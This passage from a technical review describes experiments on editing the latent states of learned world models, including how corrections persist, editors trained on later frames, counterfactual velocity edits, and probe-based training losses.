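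Yao and colleagues chose this example because it shows a visible repair followed by a decline. STORM's average gain across all the CoinRun test levels fell from 6.17 points at the edit to 2.65 at the eighth step. In contrast, the substitution's gain for DIAMOND on Cartpole rose from 5.97 points to 12.71. The gain can grow if an early correction prevents errors that would otherwise accumulate.

To find out what carries the correction forward, Yao and colleagues let the edited model take one more step, then restored part of its state to the value in the unedited run. If that part carries the correction, restoring it should remove the later gain. They separated the newest output from the memory of earlier steps, which takes a different form in each model. The table shows the substitution's average gain over steps 9 to 24.

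| Model and task | Nothing restored | Newest output restored | Memory restored |
|---|---|---|---|
| DIAMOND, Crafter | 5.43 | 0.01 | 5.40 |
| DreamerV3, Cartpole | 1.22 | 1.09 | 0.12 |
| STORM, Cartpole | 5.54 | 2.44 | 2.74 |

DIAMOND's memory consists of the three earlier frames in its input, including the edited one. Restoring the original frames made almost no difference, so the correction had already passed into the next frame. In DreamerV3, the recurrent state carried most of the correction. In STORM, both the newest code and the transformer's stored history mattered.

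Restoring only one part mixes two runs in a way the model would not normally produce, and this could itself reduce the gain. Yao and colleagues checked for this in three combinations, including DreamerV3 and STORM on Cartpole, by repeating the test after random edits of the same size. In those two, restoring the memory after a random edit had little effect, which supports their explanation. They had no such control for DIAMOND.

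These results help explain why the Rayworld edit vanished so quickly. The Rayworld transformer could use many frames that showed the old path, while DIAMOND receives only four frames and seems to rely mainly on the newest one. The purpose of the edit also matters, because correcting an error makes the state agree better with the earlier real frames, whereas moving a disc to a new place contradicts them.

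### Training an editor on later frames

The usual way to train an editor rewards it for improving the edited frame, even if the improvement doesn't last. Yao and colleagues therefore trained a second version of LoReFT on the four frames after the edit:

L_delayed = ¼ Σ (error of the frame k steps after the edit), for k = 1, 2, 3, 4.

The error is the mean squared difference from the real frame. The model stays frozen, and only the editor learns from these later errors.

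For DIAMOND on Cartpole, the sustained gain rose from 0.32 points with ordinary training to 3.24 with delayed training. The immediate gain was 0.34, with an interval that included zero, so testing only the edited frame would have missed the benefit. But the gain was again just as large when the editor was asked for no change, which suggests that it had learned another general correction.

The other results were mixed. Delayed training improved the immediate gain in three of nine combinations, the sustained gain in five, and the gain over steps 17 to 24 in six. Two of those six were still no better than the unedited run. In one of them, STORM on Crafter, the change in quality over those steps improved only from −1.88 to −1.63. On CoinRun, DIAMOND's delayed editor lowered quality by 8.67 points at the edited frame and did not recover that loss over the next eight frames.

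### Edits that lead to a different future

*Low-Rank Dynamics-Effective Latent Carriers for Counterfactual Rollout in Learned World Models* (Liu and Chen, 2026) tests whether one edit can make a model predict a requested alternative future. Its simulator contains two discs that move and collide in a square box. A recurrent model with 192 activations receives the discs' noisy positions and velocities as numbers and predicts how they will move. Its training data included trajectories in which one component of a disc's velocity suddenly changed.

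The editor doesn't use a probe. To build it, Liu and Chen ran the model on 1,024 pairs of histories that differed only in one velocity component at the final observation. For each pair, they subtracted one latent state from the other, then found the r directions that best summarised all these differences. A linear map, fitted with a ridge penalty, predicts how far to move along each direction from the current world state and the requested change. The edit is

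z\* = z + Uc,

where the columns of U are the r directions and c contains the predicted distances. Like the encoding patterns described earlier, U shows how the activations change when the world changes. The edit also keeps the rest of the latent state, whereas the inverse map overwrites it.

After the edit, the model ran for 12 steps without new observations, and Liu and Chen compared its predictions with the simulator's. Edits with one or two directions failed their tests, and four was the smallest number that passed. The editor needs only enough directions to make the requested changes, so the model's state may have more than four dimensions.

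They then fixed the method and repeated it on three newly trained models. To pass, a model needed at least 80% of its edited trajectories to meet all the criteria, both in cases without collisions and in cases where the original run had a collision and the edit changed the path enough. The first model reached 87% without collisions and 91% with them, and the second reached 100% and 92%. The third failed because it reached only 71% without collisions, though it reached 97% with them. Random edits of the same size failed in all three models, and the checks with the wrong object and the wrong time also gave the expected results.

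The same four directions could also change both velocity components at once, even though Liu and Chen had fitted them only to changes in one component. The median pass rate was 90% for models whose training data contained only one-component changes, and 98% for models whose training data also included changes in both.

Position edits show why the controls are necessary. When Liu and Chen moved a disc by 0.05 to 0.20 units, the intended edit met the basic accuracy criterion in every model, but so did a random edit and no edit at all. The discs have a radius of 0.25, so the requested movements were probably too small for the criterion to detect. Because the edits also failed the test against editing the wrong disc, Liu and Chen don't count them as successful.

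The velocity results are good evidence that an edit can last when the model carries its state forward and has no access to old observations. However, the setting is much simpler than video. The model receives and predicts the world state directly, so it doesn't have to extract velocity from pixels or draw the discs. Its training also included sudden velocity changes.

### A lasting edit can leave its original direction

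In a follow-up, *Compact but Moving*, Chen and Liu (2026) tracked the change in the activations after the edit. After one step, only 0.8–13.7% of the change's squared length remained in the original four directions. Measuring only those directions would suggest that the edit had almost disappeared, although the predicted future still followed the requested change.

For example, suppose a model has two activations and rotates them by a quarter turn at each step. An edit that adds 1 to the first activation will appear in the second activation one step later. The edit will be the same size, but a probe that reads only the first activation will not detect it at that step.

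Chen and Liu calculated how each step of the model would transform a small change. If Jₖ is the matrix of derivatives that describes this transformation at step k, an initial change δ₀ becomes approximately

δₖ ≈ Jₖ₋₁ ⋯ J₁J₀ δ₀.

They applied the same matrices to the original four directions. The transformed directions contained 86.9–97.4% of the change's squared length after one step and 87.8–98.3% after twelve. The change had therefore stayed mostly within a small set of directions, but those directions had shifted.

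To check whether the calculated change still affected predictions, Chen and Liu added it to the unedited latent state at a later step and let the model continue. Across nine trained models, this typically recovered 74–103% of the improvement from the original edit. An LSTM, a different recurrent design, gave similar results. But they derived its initial edit from the latent state that the LSTM would have had in the requested world, so they tested how an edit persists but not whether an editor could have found it.

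A probe fitted at the moment of an edit may be unsuitable for measuring whether the edit persists a few steps later. A researcher could fit a new probe for each step, but the predicted trajectory is a more direct test. The decoder in Chen and Liu's model uses all 192 activations, so it can still use the change after the change has moved within them.

### Adding a probe to the training loss

So far, the researchers have left the trained model unchanged. A developer can also train the model to represent the world state in a more readable form, by adding a probe's error to the training loss:

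L = L_prediction + λL_probe,

where λ sets the importance of the probe's error. This should improve the probe's score almost by design, so the score can't also serve as evidence that the model predicts better. The two came apart in the earlier cart-and-pole example.

There is some evidence that training directly on physical variables helps with more than probing. Liu and Chen cite Yan and colleagues (2026), who found that such training can improve planning in a world model that predicts its own latent states. Planning is a more useful test than decodability because it depends on predicting the results of actions. To test whether a probe loss improves rollouts, a researcher would need to train otherwise identical models with and without the loss and compare their predictions with the simulator's over many steps.

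Liu and Chen also improved rollouts by changing the training trajectories. They trained three versions of the same model, then gave each one an observation with a double velocity change and let it continue. The median error at the end of the rollout was 0.179 for the version trained only on ordinary trajectories, 0.130 with examples of single velocity changes added, and 0.050 with both single and double changes added. The added trajectories included examples of what happens after a sudden change in velocity, which a probe loss on ordinary trajectories would not provide.
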